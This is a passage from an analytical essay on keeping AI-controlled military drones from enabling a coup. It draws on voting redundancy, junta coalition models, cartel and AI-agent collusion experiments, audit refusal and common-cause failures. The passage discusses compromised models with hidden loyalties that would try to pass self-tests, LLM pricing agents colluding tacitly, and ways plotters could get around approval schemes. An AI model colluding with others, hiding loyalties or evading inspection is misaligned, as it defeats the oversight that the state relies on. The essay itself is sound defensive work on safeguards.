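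A state could combine the two arrangements by letting A's model fly A's drones and requiring approval from two of the three vendors to fire their weapons. This would prevent A from shooting its way into the parliament, but A could still close the building by hovering a hundred unarmed drones in a doorway. To prevent this too, the state could require each drone to land unless two of the three vendors renew its permission to fly every hour. Davidson and colleagues' remote off-switch is a simpler version of this idea.

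Each of these measures gives an enemy a way to disarm the country. Hourly permissions stop arriving if somebody jams the radio, and an attacker who breaks into an off-switch can ground a fleet on the day of an invasion. The Shuttle's designers worried about a small-scale version of this problem and required that a failing computer never cause a healthy one to declare itself failed. One protection was to require two votes to declare a computer failed. For drones, one protection could be to make permissions last much longer for units on the border than for units in the capital.

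### Identical computers and different ones

The Shuttle's four computers ran the same software, so a programming mistake could make all four wrong in the same way, and voting would not catch it. NASA's *Space Shuttle Avionics System* gives this as one reason the agency added a fifth, backup computer with independently written software, which the crew could switch to by hand. The other reason was the complexity of keeping four computers synchronized.

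Humphrey and Price report in *Flight Software Fault Tolerance via the Backup Flight System* that the main program had more than 400,000 words of code, and that testing every combination of branches would have taken more than 10,000 years of computer time. NASA considered having an isolated team write a complete second version but rejected this as too expensive. Instead, it had a different contractor write a smaller backup program that could bring the vehicle to a safe orbit or a landing. Data could pass from the main system to the backup but not the other way, so the backup could not feed bad data to the main system.

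Even so, the main and backup programs were not fully independent, because the backup team saved money by using test data from the main system. In *Shuttle Avionics Software Development Trials, Tribulations, and Successes*, Chevers recalls a test in which the two programs agreed very closely and both were wrong. The mistake would not have affected a flight much, and the team did more independent analysis afterwards. Having a second system also caused new problems. NASA's Jack Garman described how the first planned Shuttle launch, in April 1981, was delayed because the crew could not start the backup alongside the main software about 20 minutes before liftoff.

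Boeing went further with the 777, its first airliner in which computers carry all the pilot's commands to the control surfaces. Yeh (1998) writes in *Design considerations in Boeing 777 fly-by-wire computers* that the design triples everything the system depends on, including computing, electrical power, hydraulic power and communication lines. Lecture slides from KAUST, a Saudi university, list three different processors, from Intel, Motorola and AMD, each running code from a different compiler, the program that turns what programmers write into instructions for a chip. If Intel's chip had a design flaw, the two sound processors could outvote it.

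According to The Seattle Times' *Computer With Wings* (1995), the control system was so hard to build and test that Boeing had to abandon a conservative development strategy, and the final version of its key software arrived 11 months late. Different chips and compilers also don't protect against a mistake in the specification they all follow.

Models from three AI vendors are more like Boeing's three chips than the Shuttle's four copies, because each comes from a different company. Their mistakes may still be related, though, and the figure of 0.028 assumes they are not. Boeing also tripled power and communications. If all three vendors' models reach the launcher over one cable, a single break can cut them all off.

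### When three become two

If one vendor withdraws or suffers an outage and the rule still requires two approvals, both remaining vendors must approve, as in a two-key system, and the chance of blocking a lawful order rises from 0.028 to 0.19. Even brief outages matter. If each model is unavailable 5 per cent of the time and the launcher treats silence as a refusal, the overall chance of blocking a lawful order doubles to about 0.057.

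The number of approvals required has to stay fixed when models go offline, even though that makes these blockages possible. If the rule required only a majority of the models online, a plotter who controls A could knock B and C offline, and A's vote alone would be a majority.

The Shuttle's designers planned carefully for having only two computers left. If those two disagreed, they caused what Sklaroff calls a "standoff" at the steering surface, which lasted until somebody reset a channel by hand. The computers then had to test themselves. Sklaroff calculated that if these tests identified the failed computer only half the time, two computers were no safer than one. If they always identified it, the loss of the whole set was 5.5 times less likely. Self-tests would help less with AI vendors, because a compromised model, unlike a broken chip, would try to pass its test.

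### A fourth vendor as a spare

The simplest answer is to have a replacement ready. NASA describes computers, including an experimental one at its Jet Propulsion Laboratory, that kept spare units switched off until a permanent fault appeared. According to Compute! (1991), the Shuttle carried a sixth computer as a spare, which the crew could swap in while in orbit.

A fourth vendor could also vote all the time, with three approvals out of four needed. The chance of approving a seizure would then be about 0.4 per cent, and the chance of blocking a lawful order 5.2 per cent. If one vendor is compromised, a seizure gets through only if two of the three sound models err, which happens 2.8 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent under two-of-three. But if the compromised vendor withheld its approval, 27 per cent of lawful orders would be blocked. If the fourth vendor is instead kept as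 a spare, it can replace one that drops out and keep both error rates at 2.8 per cent. If the state wanted four members because of the Byzantine limit, the spare would have to be switched on and exchanging messages, since it could not relay them from storage.

An AI model is harder to keep in reserve than a spare computer. The army has to clear it for secret networks, connect it to the weapons and test it against current threats, and its maker has little reason to keep a military version up to date without steady income from it. Rotating four vendors, with each sitting out for three months in turn, would give all of them recent experience and a contract worth keeping. The state could instead draw three of the four at random for each order. A plotter who controlled two vendors would then have only an even chance that both were voting, and a failed attempt would leave a record of a model approving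 an illegal order.

The spare is also one more company that a plotter might control. If each vendor has a 0.1 chance of being compromised, the chance that at least two are compromised is 0.052 with four vendors and 0.028 with three. The spare doesn't add this risk while it stays out of the vote, but a plotter who controls A and the spare can bring the spare in by forcing B offline. The rules should therefore require a person outside all four companies to approve any substitution, and that person should be most suspicious of a substitution that becomes necessary during a political crisis.

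## When vendors can join forces against each other

A majority check among three vendors works when one is compromised, because the other two can overrule it, but it fails when two are compromised. If A's and B's models both approve an order to send armed drones into the parliament, the order goes through even if C's model refuses. Separate forces have the same weakness, since any two of three equal fleets outnumber the third.

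A single plotter who controls two of the three vendors can act whenever he likes. If different people control the two, such as A's chief executive and a hacker who has broken into B, they would have to trust each other, even though each knows that the other is willing to overthrow a government.

### Why plotters fear their partners

The economists Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin modeled this problem, with juntas in mind, in *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (2006). They published the final version in 2008 as *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*.

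Each member of a group has a fixed amount of power. Members who together have more than half of the group's power can permanently remove the rest. Some of the survivors may then have more than half of the remaining power and be able to remove others, and this goes on until nobody wants to continue. Members want first to survive and then to have as large a share of the remaining power as possible, so they prefer weak partners to strong ones. Promises don't bind anyone, and everyone can foresee what the others will do.

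We can work out which groups last by starting with the smallest. A group of one is stable. In a group of two, the stronger member has more than half the power and removes the weaker, so the group doesn't last. In general, a group is stable if no smaller stable group within it has more than half of its total power. If several stable groups could win, the one with the least total power does, because its members get larger shares than they would in any of the others.

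Suppose members A, B and C have powers of 3, 4 and 5. The total is 12, so none of them has more than half alone. A and B could together remove C, but B would then remove A. Expecting this, A refuses. For the same reason, neither A nor B will join C. The group of three is therefore stable, even though any two members could together remove the third.

If a fourth member with a power of 10 joins, the total is 22 and a winning group needs more than 11. The members with 3, 4 and 5 have 12 between them and know they will hold together afterwards, so they remove the strongest member. It can't save itself by offering the member with 5 an alliance, because that member would then be alone with a partner twice as strong. An alliance with two members doesn't help either, since the strongest member outweighs any two of the others combined.

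A weak newcomer can be just as disruptive. If the fourth member has a power of 2, it and the members with powers of 3 and 4 together hold 9 of the total 14. They remove the member with a power of 5, which was safe until the newcomer arrived.

The economist Gordon Tullock argued that the members of a junta plot against one another until only one is left. In a paper that discusses this claim, Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin accept that nothing in such a regime stops members from removing one another. But in their model the plotting often stops before one member is left, and they expect juntas of three to be more common than juntas of two.

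"Stable" here means only that the members keep their places. The 10 could be a country's human army, and the 3, 4 and 5 could be three AI vendors, each controlled by somebody who wants power. The same calculation then describes three vendors that defeat the army and govern together, with no reason to turn on each other.

### Stable numbers of vendors

Frontier vendors might be nearly equal in strength. Three nearly equal members are stable, for the reason given above. With four, any three have about three quarters of the power and will hold together, so one member loses its place. Five and six are also unstable, because three members out of five have about 60 per cent of the power, and some group of three out of six will have slightly more than half, since the members are not exactly equal. Seven is stable, because three members are too few to win and any winning group of four, five or six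 would break up afterwards.

| Nearly equal vendors | Smallest group that could win | Smallest winning group that would last | Is the whole stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | No |
| 3 | 2 | None short of all three | Yes |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | No |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | No |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | No |
| 7 | 4 | None short of all seven | Yes |
| 8 to 14 | 4 to 7 | 7 | No |
| 15 | 8 | None short of all fifteen | Yes |

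Each stable size is one more than double the previous one, which gives 1, 3, 7 and 15. Acemoglu and colleagues list the same sizes in the 2008 version. A state that goes from three vendors to four therefore loses stability and doesn't regain it until it has seven.

Instability among four vendors matters more to a defence ministry than instability among eight. An alliance that could win and would last needs three members if there are four vendors but seven if there are eight, and a secret plot among seven companies is hard to imagine.

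The best number also depends on whom the compromised vendors serve. If they all serve one plotter, five vendors are safer than three, because a compromised majority is less likely. If each serves a different plotter and the model is right, three are safer than five, because two compromised vendors won't risk acting. With a 0.1 chance of compromise each, three vendors are dangerous only if all three are compromised (probability 0.001), while five are dangerous if at least three are (probability 0.009). A state that doesn't know which case it faces should probably worry more about the single plotter, since a skilled hacker with one good method might use it on several companies.

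Four vendors can also be stable if they are very unequal. Suppose they hold 47, 28, 14 and 11 per cent of the force. The three smaller vendors together hold 53 per cent and could remove the largest, but the second-largest would then outweigh the other two and remove them, so those two refuse. The largest can't win alone, and nobody wants to join it because it outweighs any two of the others and could remove its ally next. This balance is easy to upset. If the three smaller shares shift to 24, 16 and 13 per cent, none of those vendors outweighs the other two, so they can trust one another and will remove the largest.

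### What would let a pair hold together

Three vendors are stable in the model only because the winning pair would break up. Several things could keep it together.

A modest advantage for defenders can make a seizure easier to organise. Suppose attackers need 60 per cent of the force to win, meaning that they must be one and a half times as strong as the defenders. If there are three equal vendors, A and B together have two thirds of the force, so they can still remove C. Neither would then have the 60 per cent needed to remove the other. Both can therefore join the plot without fear of being removed next, and three vendors are no longer stable.

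For any share needed to win, each stable size is the smallest whole number greater than the previous stable size divided by that share. With a share of 0.6, the stable sizes are 1, 2, 4, 7 and 12. With a share of 0.7, they are 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8. Three is stable again because A and B together hold two thirds, which is no longer enough to defeat C.

Exactly equal powers have much the same effect as a small defensive advantage. If A and B are exactly equal, neither has more than half of their combined power, so they can coexist. The stable sizes are then 1, 2, 4 and 8. Separate forces are realistically only nearly equal, because fleets never stay exactly equal for long. Under joint approval, however, each vendor has one vote, so the votes are exactly equal and these sizes, which exclude three, apply to the voting panel.

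Collusion between vendors matters only if the panel can vote its own members out of power, which a panel that just approves or refuses orders can't do. But if drones needed permission from two of the three vendors every hour to keep flying, A and B could ground C's drones by renewing only each other's permission. A and B would then have a guarantee against betrayal that they couldn't give each other on their own. Once C's drones were grounded, A and B would each need the other's approval to fly, so neither could turn on the other without grounding its own drones.

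The rules could make such an alliance less attractive by grounding all three fleets whenever two vendors refuse to renew the third, until a court investigates the dispute. An enemy could then ground the drones by provoking a quarrel among the vendors, so the state might apply the rule only in the capital. The state should also keep the panel from changing its own membership or voting rule. *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions about how cautiously voters judge a change, majority rule among three is one of the few rules that would survive a vote on its own replacement. That is mildly encouraging, but the proof deals with voters choosing between rules, while plotting vendors would be trying to take each other's weapons.

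If A and B plotted together, their engineers could also write shared control software that needed a key from each company before any drone could fire. The partners would then no longer depend on each other's word. Generals in a junta have never had as good a safeguard, because each keeps his own troops whatever he has promised.

Finally, a pair may form because each partner expects to win the later fight. In the model everyone knows who is stronger, so the weaker partner refuses. But suppose A and B are so closely matched that each thinks it has an even chance of winning. Let sole power be worth 1, a third of the power 1/3, and being removed −L. Joining the pair is then worth 1/2 − L/2. If L is less than 1/3, this is more than the 1/3 each gets by refusing, so both may take the gamble and break up the group of three. Sudan after Bashir's fall looks a little like this. If either of its two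 rival generals had been sure he was the weaker, he would have had good reason to keep the intelligence service armed.

### What the study of states adds

Scholars of international relations have argued since the 1960s about how many great powers make for peace. Deutsch and Singer (1964), in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, expected wars to become rarer and less intense as the world moved from two dominant powers towards many. Wayman, in *Bipolarity and War*, explains their two reasons. With many powers, an enemy on one issue is often an ally on another, so the same two sides don't oppose each other in every dispute. Countries watching several rivals also give less attention to each, which makes a runaway arms race between any two less likely.

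Kenneth Waltz argued in 1964 that two powers are safer than many. As Wayman recounts, he thought the United States and the Soviet Union could each deter an attack by the other and restrain their own allies, as the United States restrained Britain and France over Suez in 1956. He accepted that having many powers divides attention, but thought this led to miscalculation. Waltz (2000) still held that more powers make it harder to judge how strong each one is and how well a coalition will hold together.

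His point about coalitions also applies well to AI vendors. In a country with two fleets, A's commander has to compare A with B. With three, he must also guess whether B and C would fight together. If A and B train together to defend the parliament, C's commander might reasonably see the exercise as the start of an alliance. Joint exercises should therefore include every fleet.

Wayman tries to reconcile the two sides by separating how power is distributed from how countries form alliances. Using data on wars among major powers from 1816 to 1965, he finds that wars were smaller when two states were far stronger than the rest. Division into two hostile blocs was associated with more war in the twentieth century, though apparently not in the nineteenth. In 1914, for example, several powers of similar strength needed their allies too much to risk losing them, and Germany backed Austria-Hungary's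 quarrel with Serbia into a general war. By analogy, four vendors that have sorted themselves into two pairs, perhaps by investing in one another, combine the drawbacks of having four vendors with those of having two. The weaker vendor in a pair can start a fight that the stronger one has to join.

The evidence on states is hard to turn into a rule for vendors. Researchers can't run experiments that vary the number of superpowers, and studies have given contradictory answers even to the related question of whether equal power is safer than unequal power. Powell's *Stability and the Distribution of Power* (1996) cites one study that found equality more stable and two that found the opposite.

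Because there are few cases to study, formal models derive what rational states would do. *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power* (Wagner, 1986) shows that systems of two, three, four or five states can all be stable when one state's gain is another's loss, and that three is the most stable number in a well-defined sense. Among the distributions of power that lead to peace, the more stable ones are unequal, which fits the example of 47, 28, 14 and 11 per cent. Wagner also finds that conflict of interest makes a system more stable, and that states may become less secure if they can make binding agreements. The shared lock illustrates why, since rivals who can't trust each other have trouble conspiring.

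Wagner credits Emerson Niou and Robert Powell with noticing that a threatened state could save itself by giving an attacker some of its resources. Suppose three states have 30, 33 and 37 per cent of all resources, and the larger two attack the smallest. The smallest can give 13 of its 30 per cent to the largest, which then has exactly half. The middle state now has to side with the smallest, because they can hold off the largest only by combining their 33 and 17 per cent, and so all three survive.

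A vendor could give one attacker the keys to some of its drones. The vendor would survive, but one plotter would control half the country's armed machines. Van Belle (1998), in *Balance of Power and System Stability*, notes that the balance-of-power literature defines stability as the survival of all participants. Ordeshook, Niou and Rose, in a 1989 book, call a system stable if no state faces a loss of sovereignty. They distinguish this from resource stability, in which shares change only because economies grow at different rates. A vendor's survival after a coup matters little to a parliament, so a ministry needs something closer to resource stability, in which vendors' shares change only because their contracts grow at different rates.

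### How companies differ from juntas and states

The model of juntas assumes that removal is permanent. But a company that loses its drones in a coup still has its staff, data and foreign customers, and it may have kept hidden access to the drones. If losers can return, attacking them is less worthwhile. However, a company that can survive defeat also has less to lose from a gamble, so L is small. The people who control the company may have much more to lose, since a failed coup can send them to prison. Holding executives personally liable, instead of fining their companies, would make a risky alliance less tempting.

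Another assumption in the model is that every member wants power. Most companies want contracts, and the easiest way to keep a defence contract is to stay out of a coup. This is a good reason to treat the stable sizes as a worst case. But a company that doesn't want to rule might still join an alliance to avoid being on the losing side, just as Sudan's generals joined the move against Bashir because they feared being outflanked. Companies that deal with one another for years can also learn to cooperate without making any promises.

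Companies often merge voluntarily, which armies rarely do. A's owners could legally buy B years before anyone attempted a coup, reducing three vendors to two, one of them with two thirds of the force. A ministry can protect itself with contracts requiring that, if a vendor is sold, its drones go to another vendor or stay grounded until the ministry has reviewed the sale.

Unlike the members of a junta, companies are also subject to a government that may be able to punish them. Suppose human forces have a share h of a country's armed strength, and three equal vendors split the rest. Two vendors together have 2(1 − h)/3, which is less than half if h is more than a quarter. If h is 30 per cent, for instance, the human forces and the loyal vendor have 53 per cent against the plotters' 47, provided that both fight.

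The same army could also take power with the help of any one vendor, because together they would again have 53 per cent. No choice of shares avoids this, since whenever two vendors are too weak to win, the army and the third vendor are strong enough. An army with more than half of all armed strength could stop all three vendors alone, but it could also seize power alone. The human forces would therefore need their own divisions of command, and their soldiers might still refuse to take part in a coup.

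## Collusion among few sellers, and what carries over to a coup

Members of a junta who fall out seldom deal with one another again, but AI vendors may bid against each other for decades. Rivals in that position sometimes stop competing without ever agreeing to, because each expects the others to retaliate if it competes. Economists call this tacit collusion and have studied closely how it depends on the number of sellers. "Two Are Few and Four Are Many", a well-known paper from 2004, concludes that four companies are too many to keep a price up. If so, four AI vendors might seem too many to plot a coup.

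### The repeated price game

*The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), written for the European Commission, sets out the standard theory. Several sellers offer the same product at the same cost, and buyers choose the cheapest. If the sale happens only once, each seller can gain by charging slightly less than the others, so the price falls to cost.

Now suppose that n sellers meet in every period. They all charge a high price and split the total profit π equally, and each expects that if anyone undercuts, everybody will charge cost price from then on. A seller that undercuts takes all of π once and nothing afterwards. A seller that holds the price gets π/n in every period. Let δ be what one euro in the next period is worth today, a number between 0 and 1. The stream of shares is then worth π/n × (1 + δ + δ² + …), which equals π/(n(1 − δ)). Holding the price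 pays if this is at least π, which means that

δ ≥ (n − 1)/n.

For collusion to last, two sellers must value the next period at least half as much as the present one. The minimum rises to two thirds with three sellers and three quarters with four, because each extra seller makes everyone's share smaller while undercutting still wins the whole market.

By this condition, whether four sellers are too many to collude depends on how often they set prices, because that affects δ. At an interest rate of 10 per cent a year, sellers who set prices once a year have a δ of 0.91, and as many as eleven of them could keep the price up. If they set prices only every five years, δ is 0.62 and at most two could. Ivaldi and colleagues mention that the US government bought vaccines in bulk to undo collusion, since larger and rarer orders make undercutting more rewarding and retaliation slower. A defence ministry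 could do the same by awarding its AI contracts in a few large rounds, though it would be committed to each choice for longer.

Collusion is harder when sellers have unequal market shares. A seller with a share s of the market will keep to the agreed price only if δ is at least 1 − s, so a seller with a tenth of the market must value next period's profit at least 0.9 times as much as this period's. Rapid innovation also weakens collusion, because a company that expects to leap ahead of its rivals has little reason to fear their retaliation. This may be more true of frontier AI than of a slow-changing industry such as cement.

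### What happens in the laboratory

The theory shows when collusion could last, but sellers who never speak to each other still have to reach it. Economists have tested whether they do by paying people to run imaginary firms. In most of these experiments, each participant chooses how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises.

*From Imitation to Collusion* (Oechssler, Roomets and Roth, 2015) used a typical market, in which the price is 100 minus total output and each unit costs 1 to make. Firms acting as one would produce 49.5 units in total and sell them at 50.5. If two firms each choose the most profitable output given the other's, they produce 66 units in total and the price is 34. Four firms doing the same produce 79.2 units at a price of 20.8. Economists call this outcome the Nash equilibrium and treat output below it as collusion.

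Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004) pooled 19 earlier experiments with two to five firms whose players could not communicate. *Tacit versus Overt Collusion Firm Asymmetries and Numbers* (Davies and Olczak, 2008) reports that only the two-firm markets produced less than the Nash output on average. In Huck and his co-authors' own experiments, some pairs colluded, groups of three produced roughly the Nash output, and groups of four or five never colluded.

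That left the effect of adding a fourth firm uncertain. Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr (2018), in *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies*, pooled the existing studies again and added two experiments with 368 participants. They found that collusion falls when the number of firms rises from two to three, and again from three to four, whether the firms set prices or quantities and whether they are alike or different.

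These experiments don't show why the number of firms matters. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* attributes the effect to changes in incentives, or in how obvious the collusive choice is, rather than purely to the number of firms. If that is right, a state might get much of the benefit of a fourth vendor by raising what each of three vendors would gain by refusing to collude.

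Most experiments last a few dozen rounds, but vendors have years to get used to one another. Oechssler and colleagues ran markets for 1,200 rounds of four seconds each. Three of the six pairs settled at the output that maximised joint profit, and the other three near the Nash level. None of the six groups of four became permanently collusive. One came close after about 800 rounds and then fell back, and the groups' average output stayed above the Nash level throughout.

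The contrast is clear, though there were only six markets of each size. The evidence on three firms is less clear. Oechssler and colleagues were following up a 1,200-round experiment by Friedman and others, in which groups of three did drift into collusion. Three firms behave much more like four in short experiments, but with enough time they can behave like two. The long experiments are probably the better guide for companies that expect to supply the same ministry for twenty years.

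### When the sellers can talk

Vendors planning a coup together would need to talk a good deal, so experiments that forbid communication are a poor match. *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence* (Fonseca, Li and Normann, 2018) reports an experiment in which 180 people played in markets of two, four or six firms for 24 rounds. In half the markets, players could send each other typed messages before every round. The table shows how often every firm in a market chose the output that maximised joint profit, give or take one unit.

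| Firms in the market | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23% of rounds | 63% of rounds |
| 4 | 0% | 67% |
| 6 | 0% | 49% |

When players could send messages, average output was statistically indistinguishable from the joint optimum at every group size. Players used the messages partly to agree on a target. The four-firm groups used the number 12, almost exactly each firm's share of the joint optimum, far more often than the other groups did. Silent groups of four therefore seem to have failed mainly because nobody could propose a number.

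The number of sellers matters more if one defector can ruin the rest. Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, ran similar experiments in which firms set prices and the one with the lowest price took the whole market. Talking raised profits for any number of firms, but the gain did not rise steadily with that number. Fonseca and colleagues report that cooperation in those markets broke down as the number of firms grew, even when the players could talk. They suggest this happens because a single undercutter leaves the others with nothing for that round, whereas cheated firms in the quantity game lose only part of their profit. A coup seems closer to the price game, since one accomplice who warns the government in time can ruin the plot for everyone.

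Real cartels also suggest that people who can talk to each other can collude in fairly large groups. Davies and Olczak examined 41 cartels that the European Commission successfully prosecuted between 1990 and 2006. The median cartel had five members and the mean was six, and the members often differed greatly in size. They also looked at mergers that the Commission restricted because it feared tacit collusion afterwards. Two large companies of similar size nearly always dominated those markets, but only five of the 41 cartels fit that pattern.

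Part of the difference may be a selection effect, because the cartels on record are those that got caught. Small groups may also have less need of a cartel. *Explicit vs tacit collusion* (Garrod and Olczak, 2017) models firms that can secretly share information to avoid price wars but risk a penalty for doing so. In the model, illegal cartels are least likely among a few similar firms, because these do well enough without one. Vendors who want to overthrow a government can't rely on tacit collusion and have to conspire explicitly. The cartel record gives little reason to think that four or five people couldn't.

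### AI agents as sellers

Companies have begun to let AI agents set prices, and experiments with these agents are the closest thing to a test of whether different vendors' models collude. The agents have a simple instruction to earn as much as possible over the long run and cannot communicate, so any collusion is tacit.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, had an agent built on DeepSeek-R1, an open model, run each firm in a repeated price game. Two agents raised prices 22 per cent above the competitive level, three 36 per cent, four 11 per cent and five 3 per cent. Three agents didn't necessarily collude more fully than two, because the competitive price is lower with more sellers, which leaves more room to raise it. The three agents also took longer to reach their high price. Still, the result for three fits badly with the idea that collusion among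 three is rare, and the drop at four resembles the results with people.

Differences between agents often weakened the collusion. The price rise fell from 22 per cent to 10 when one of two agents aimed only for short-term gains, and to 7 when one had less data about past prices. Pairing a language model with an older type of algorithm that learns by trial and error left a price rise of at most 8 per cent. But pairing a large language model with a smaller one made almost no difference, because the smaller one followed the larger one's lead.

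Those agents all ran on one developer's models or on the older algorithm. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested whether agents built on different vendors' models collude less. Each market had four firms, run by the cheapest versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek in eleven mixtures, and Lee ran each mixture 20 times for 200 rounds. On an index where 0 means competitive profits and 100 means monopoly profits, markets with four Claude agents averaged 79, four Gemini agents 72 and four DeepSeek agents 24. Four GPT agents averaged −15 because their prices mostly drifted so high that customers left, not because they competed.

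Mixing vendors did not reliably reduce collusion. The mixed markets averaged 31 and the single-model markets 40, a difference that could easily be chance. The most collusive market, with two Gemini and two Claude agents, averaged 92. Only the market with one agent from each vendor was clearly below the single-model average, at 2. GPT's behavior, rather than variety, could account for most of that effect, because the three mixtures that paired GPT with one other model averaged about 7.

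*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) studied markets in which two AI-run firms chose how much to produce, including pairs that used models from different providers. According to Lee's summary, these mixed pairs colluded about as much as pairs running the same model. Both experiments cover only a few models in artificial markets, and Lee expects the ranking of models to change within months. But they are evidence against assuming that models will compete just because their makers do.

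Lee's agents also kept prices high in a way the theory doesn't describe. In every run, all the Gemini agents opened at 3.00 and all the Claude agents at 2.50, although a monopoly would have charged 2.05. After about 30 rounds these agents largely stopped reacting, and when a rival undercut them they lowered their own price only about one time in five, so fear of retaliation can't explain much of this. The agents started from similar habits and then mostly left their prices alone. Models from several vendors might likewise approve the same bad order without plotting, if their training has given them the same habits.

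### A prize that comes once

Sellers who collude on price keep to the arrangement because they expect the others to retaliate if they cheat, and nothing equivalent holds a coup together. Ivaldi and colleagues note that firms could not tacitly collude if they did not expect to meet again. Vendors who seize a state together may well meet again, but by then the stronger partner may have removed the weaker one.

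Their treatment of booms shows how much the size of the prize matters. When demand is unusually high, undercutting pays more than usual while the later punishment stays the same. Suppose that the profit this period is k times its normal level and will then return to normal. The same algebra as before shows that n sellers can keep the price up only if

k(n − 1) ≤ δ/(1 − δ).

With yearly prices and 10 per cent interest, the right-hand side is 10. Two sellers can then trust each other in a year up to ten times as profitable as normal, three in a year up to five times, and four in a year up to about three times. Control of a state is probably worth far more than ten years of defence contracts, and there would be no normal years afterwards in which to punish a cheat. So years of quiet cooperation on prices would give vendors little reason to trust each other in a coup.

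Patient vendors can sustain a price ring because they value the future profits that a price war would destroy. The same patience should keep them out of a coup, which would put all of those profits at risk in one attempt. An impatient vendor, perhaps one close to bankruptcy, undermines price rings and may be the most likely to gamble on a plot. A ministry that bargained its vendors down to zero profit would save money but leave them with less to lose from joining a coup.

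Plotters also have trouble dividing what they win. Sellers can share a market in any proportion, and identical firms in laboratory experiments had an obvious equal split. An army has one commander, and it is hard to see how plotters could split that command. Davies and Olczak describe a price-setting experiment in which prices were highest with two equal firms and lowest with three unequal ones. Vendors of very different sizes might find it even harder to agree on who should govern.

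### Counting accomplices

To keep a price high, almost every seller has to cooperate, since an outsider can undercut the rest. The median cartel in Davies and Olczak's sample covered about 90 per cent of its market. A coup needs only enough vendors to win. If half of all armed force is enough, that means two of three equal vendors, or four of seven. The laboratory finding about four sellers concerns groups in which all four have to cooperate, so the equivalent for separate forces is seven vendors, because a coup would need four of them. A coup would need every vendor only if each one had to approve the action.

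The reasoning behind the (n − 1)/n condition carries over to accomplices, though the formula doesn't. An extra partner reduces everyone's share of the prize but not what a partner can gain by defecting, which here means reporting the plot. Suppose taking the state is worth 100, split equally, the plot succeeds half the time, and each partner loses 10 if it fails. Joining is then worth 50/m − 5 to each of m partners, which is 20 with two partners, about 12 with three and 7.5 with four. If a vendor that reports the plot can expect a reward worth 10, plots of two or three go ahead, but a plot of four falls apart. The state would then need seven vendors.

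The reward for informing matters at least as much as the number of partners. If it were worth 25 instead of 10, even a plot of two would collapse, and three vendors would be enough. These numbers are invented, and the calculation ignores the danger to an informer whom nobody believes. Even so, a law promising immunity and a share of the plotters' contracts to the first company that produces evidence would cost much less than four more vendors.

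Quinlivan's point that every recruit endangers the secret applies here. If each accomplice has a one-in-five chance of giving the plot away, the chance of a leak is 36 per cent with two accomplices, 49 per cent with three and 59 per cent with four. Prosecuted cartels show that groups of five or six form despite such risks. But plotters risk prison or worse, while price-fixers risk mostly fines, so the cartel record may overstate how many people would take part in a coup.

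None of this restrains a single hacker who controls several vendors' systems, because the hacker doesn't have to share the prize and has no partner who could reveal the plot.

The claim that "four are many" applies to the number of accomplices in a plot between separate people, but it is weaker there than the experiments suggest, because plotters can talk. The experiments in which players could not talk are relevant to a different danger, that several vendors' systems coordinate without anyone arranging it. For that danger, the results with people suggest that two vendors are clearly worse than four, with three somewhere in between. The experiments with AI agents suggest that the danger also depends on which models are used.

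### A shared refusal of audits

The theory of tacit collusion fits smaller kinds of cooperation among vendors much better than it fits a coup. Suppose a ministry asks its vendors every year to open their training data to inspectors. If one agrees, the others look suspicious and will probably have to follow. If all refuse, the ministry can hardly drop them all, and they all keep their secrets. The vendors don't have to discuss this, because the request comes every year, each can see what the others do, and a vendor that agrees permanently loses the benefit of joint refusal.

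Suppose each of n vendors earns a profit of C a year from its contract and values keeping the inspectors out at b a year. A vendor that lets them in while the others refuse takes over the others' contracts for one year, gaining (n − 1)C. After that, every vendor accepts inspection and the contracts return to equal shares. At 10 per cent interest, refusing for ever is worth 11b, so the joint refusal holds if 11b is at least (n − 1)C. Secrecy must therefore be worth at least 9 per cent of a contract's profit with two vendors, 18 per cent with three and 27 per cent with four. Here each extra vendor makes the collusion harder to sustain, as in the price game.

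The ministry can do more by raising the reward. If the first vendor to cooperate won the others' contracts for five years, secrecy would have to be worth 38 per cent of a contract's profit with two vendors, 76 per cent with three and more than the whole profit with four. But a ministry that relies on several vendors to prevent a coup can't believably threaten to hand all its drones to one of them. It could exclude armed machines and offer contracts for logistics, translation or office software as the prize.

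Rules without penalties are unlikely to be enough. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues gave AI agents acting as firms in a simulated market a written ban on collusion, and it made no reliable difference. When a separate system watched the market and applied published penalties, severe collusion fell from 50 per cent of runs to 5.6 per cent. Company lawyers may read a contract more carefully than the agents read the ban, but the result suggests that a duty to accept inspection should come with an automatic penalty, such as a cut in payments for every month of delay.

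Vendors could also keep quiet about one another's faults. A company that finds a hidden loyalty in a rival's model might say nothing if it expects the rival to search its own models in return. If one compromised vendor is enough for a coup to succeed, adding a second vendor makes the state safer only when a rival is more likely than not to expose a hidden loyalty, and mutual silence could bring that chance close to zero. Ivaldi and colleagues stress that collusion is hard to sustain when firms can't see who broke the agreement. The ministry should therefore let a company report a rival's fault in confidence, and later present the fault as its own inspectors' finding.

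## Whether separate vendors fail separately

Several vendors can be compromised at once without conspiring. If vendors A, B and C all use the same file-transfer program, a hacker who finds a flaw in it may get into all three in one night. If each vendor has a 0.1 chance of being compromised and break-ins are independent, the chance that two particular vendors are both compromised is 0.01. If hackers usually get in through flaws that both vendors share, the chance is closer to 0.1.

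Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event or flaw makes several supposedly separate systems fail together. Such failures limit how much safety a state can gain by adding vendors.

### The floor under redundancy

Rausand's lecture slides on risk assessment, *Common Cause Failures*, distinguish the root cause, which explains why one part failed, from the coupling factor, which explains why several did. In one of his examples, damp air makes all the gas detectors in a room more likely to fail. The detectors may still fail months apart. A plotter could likewise compromise three vendors at different times through one shared weakness.

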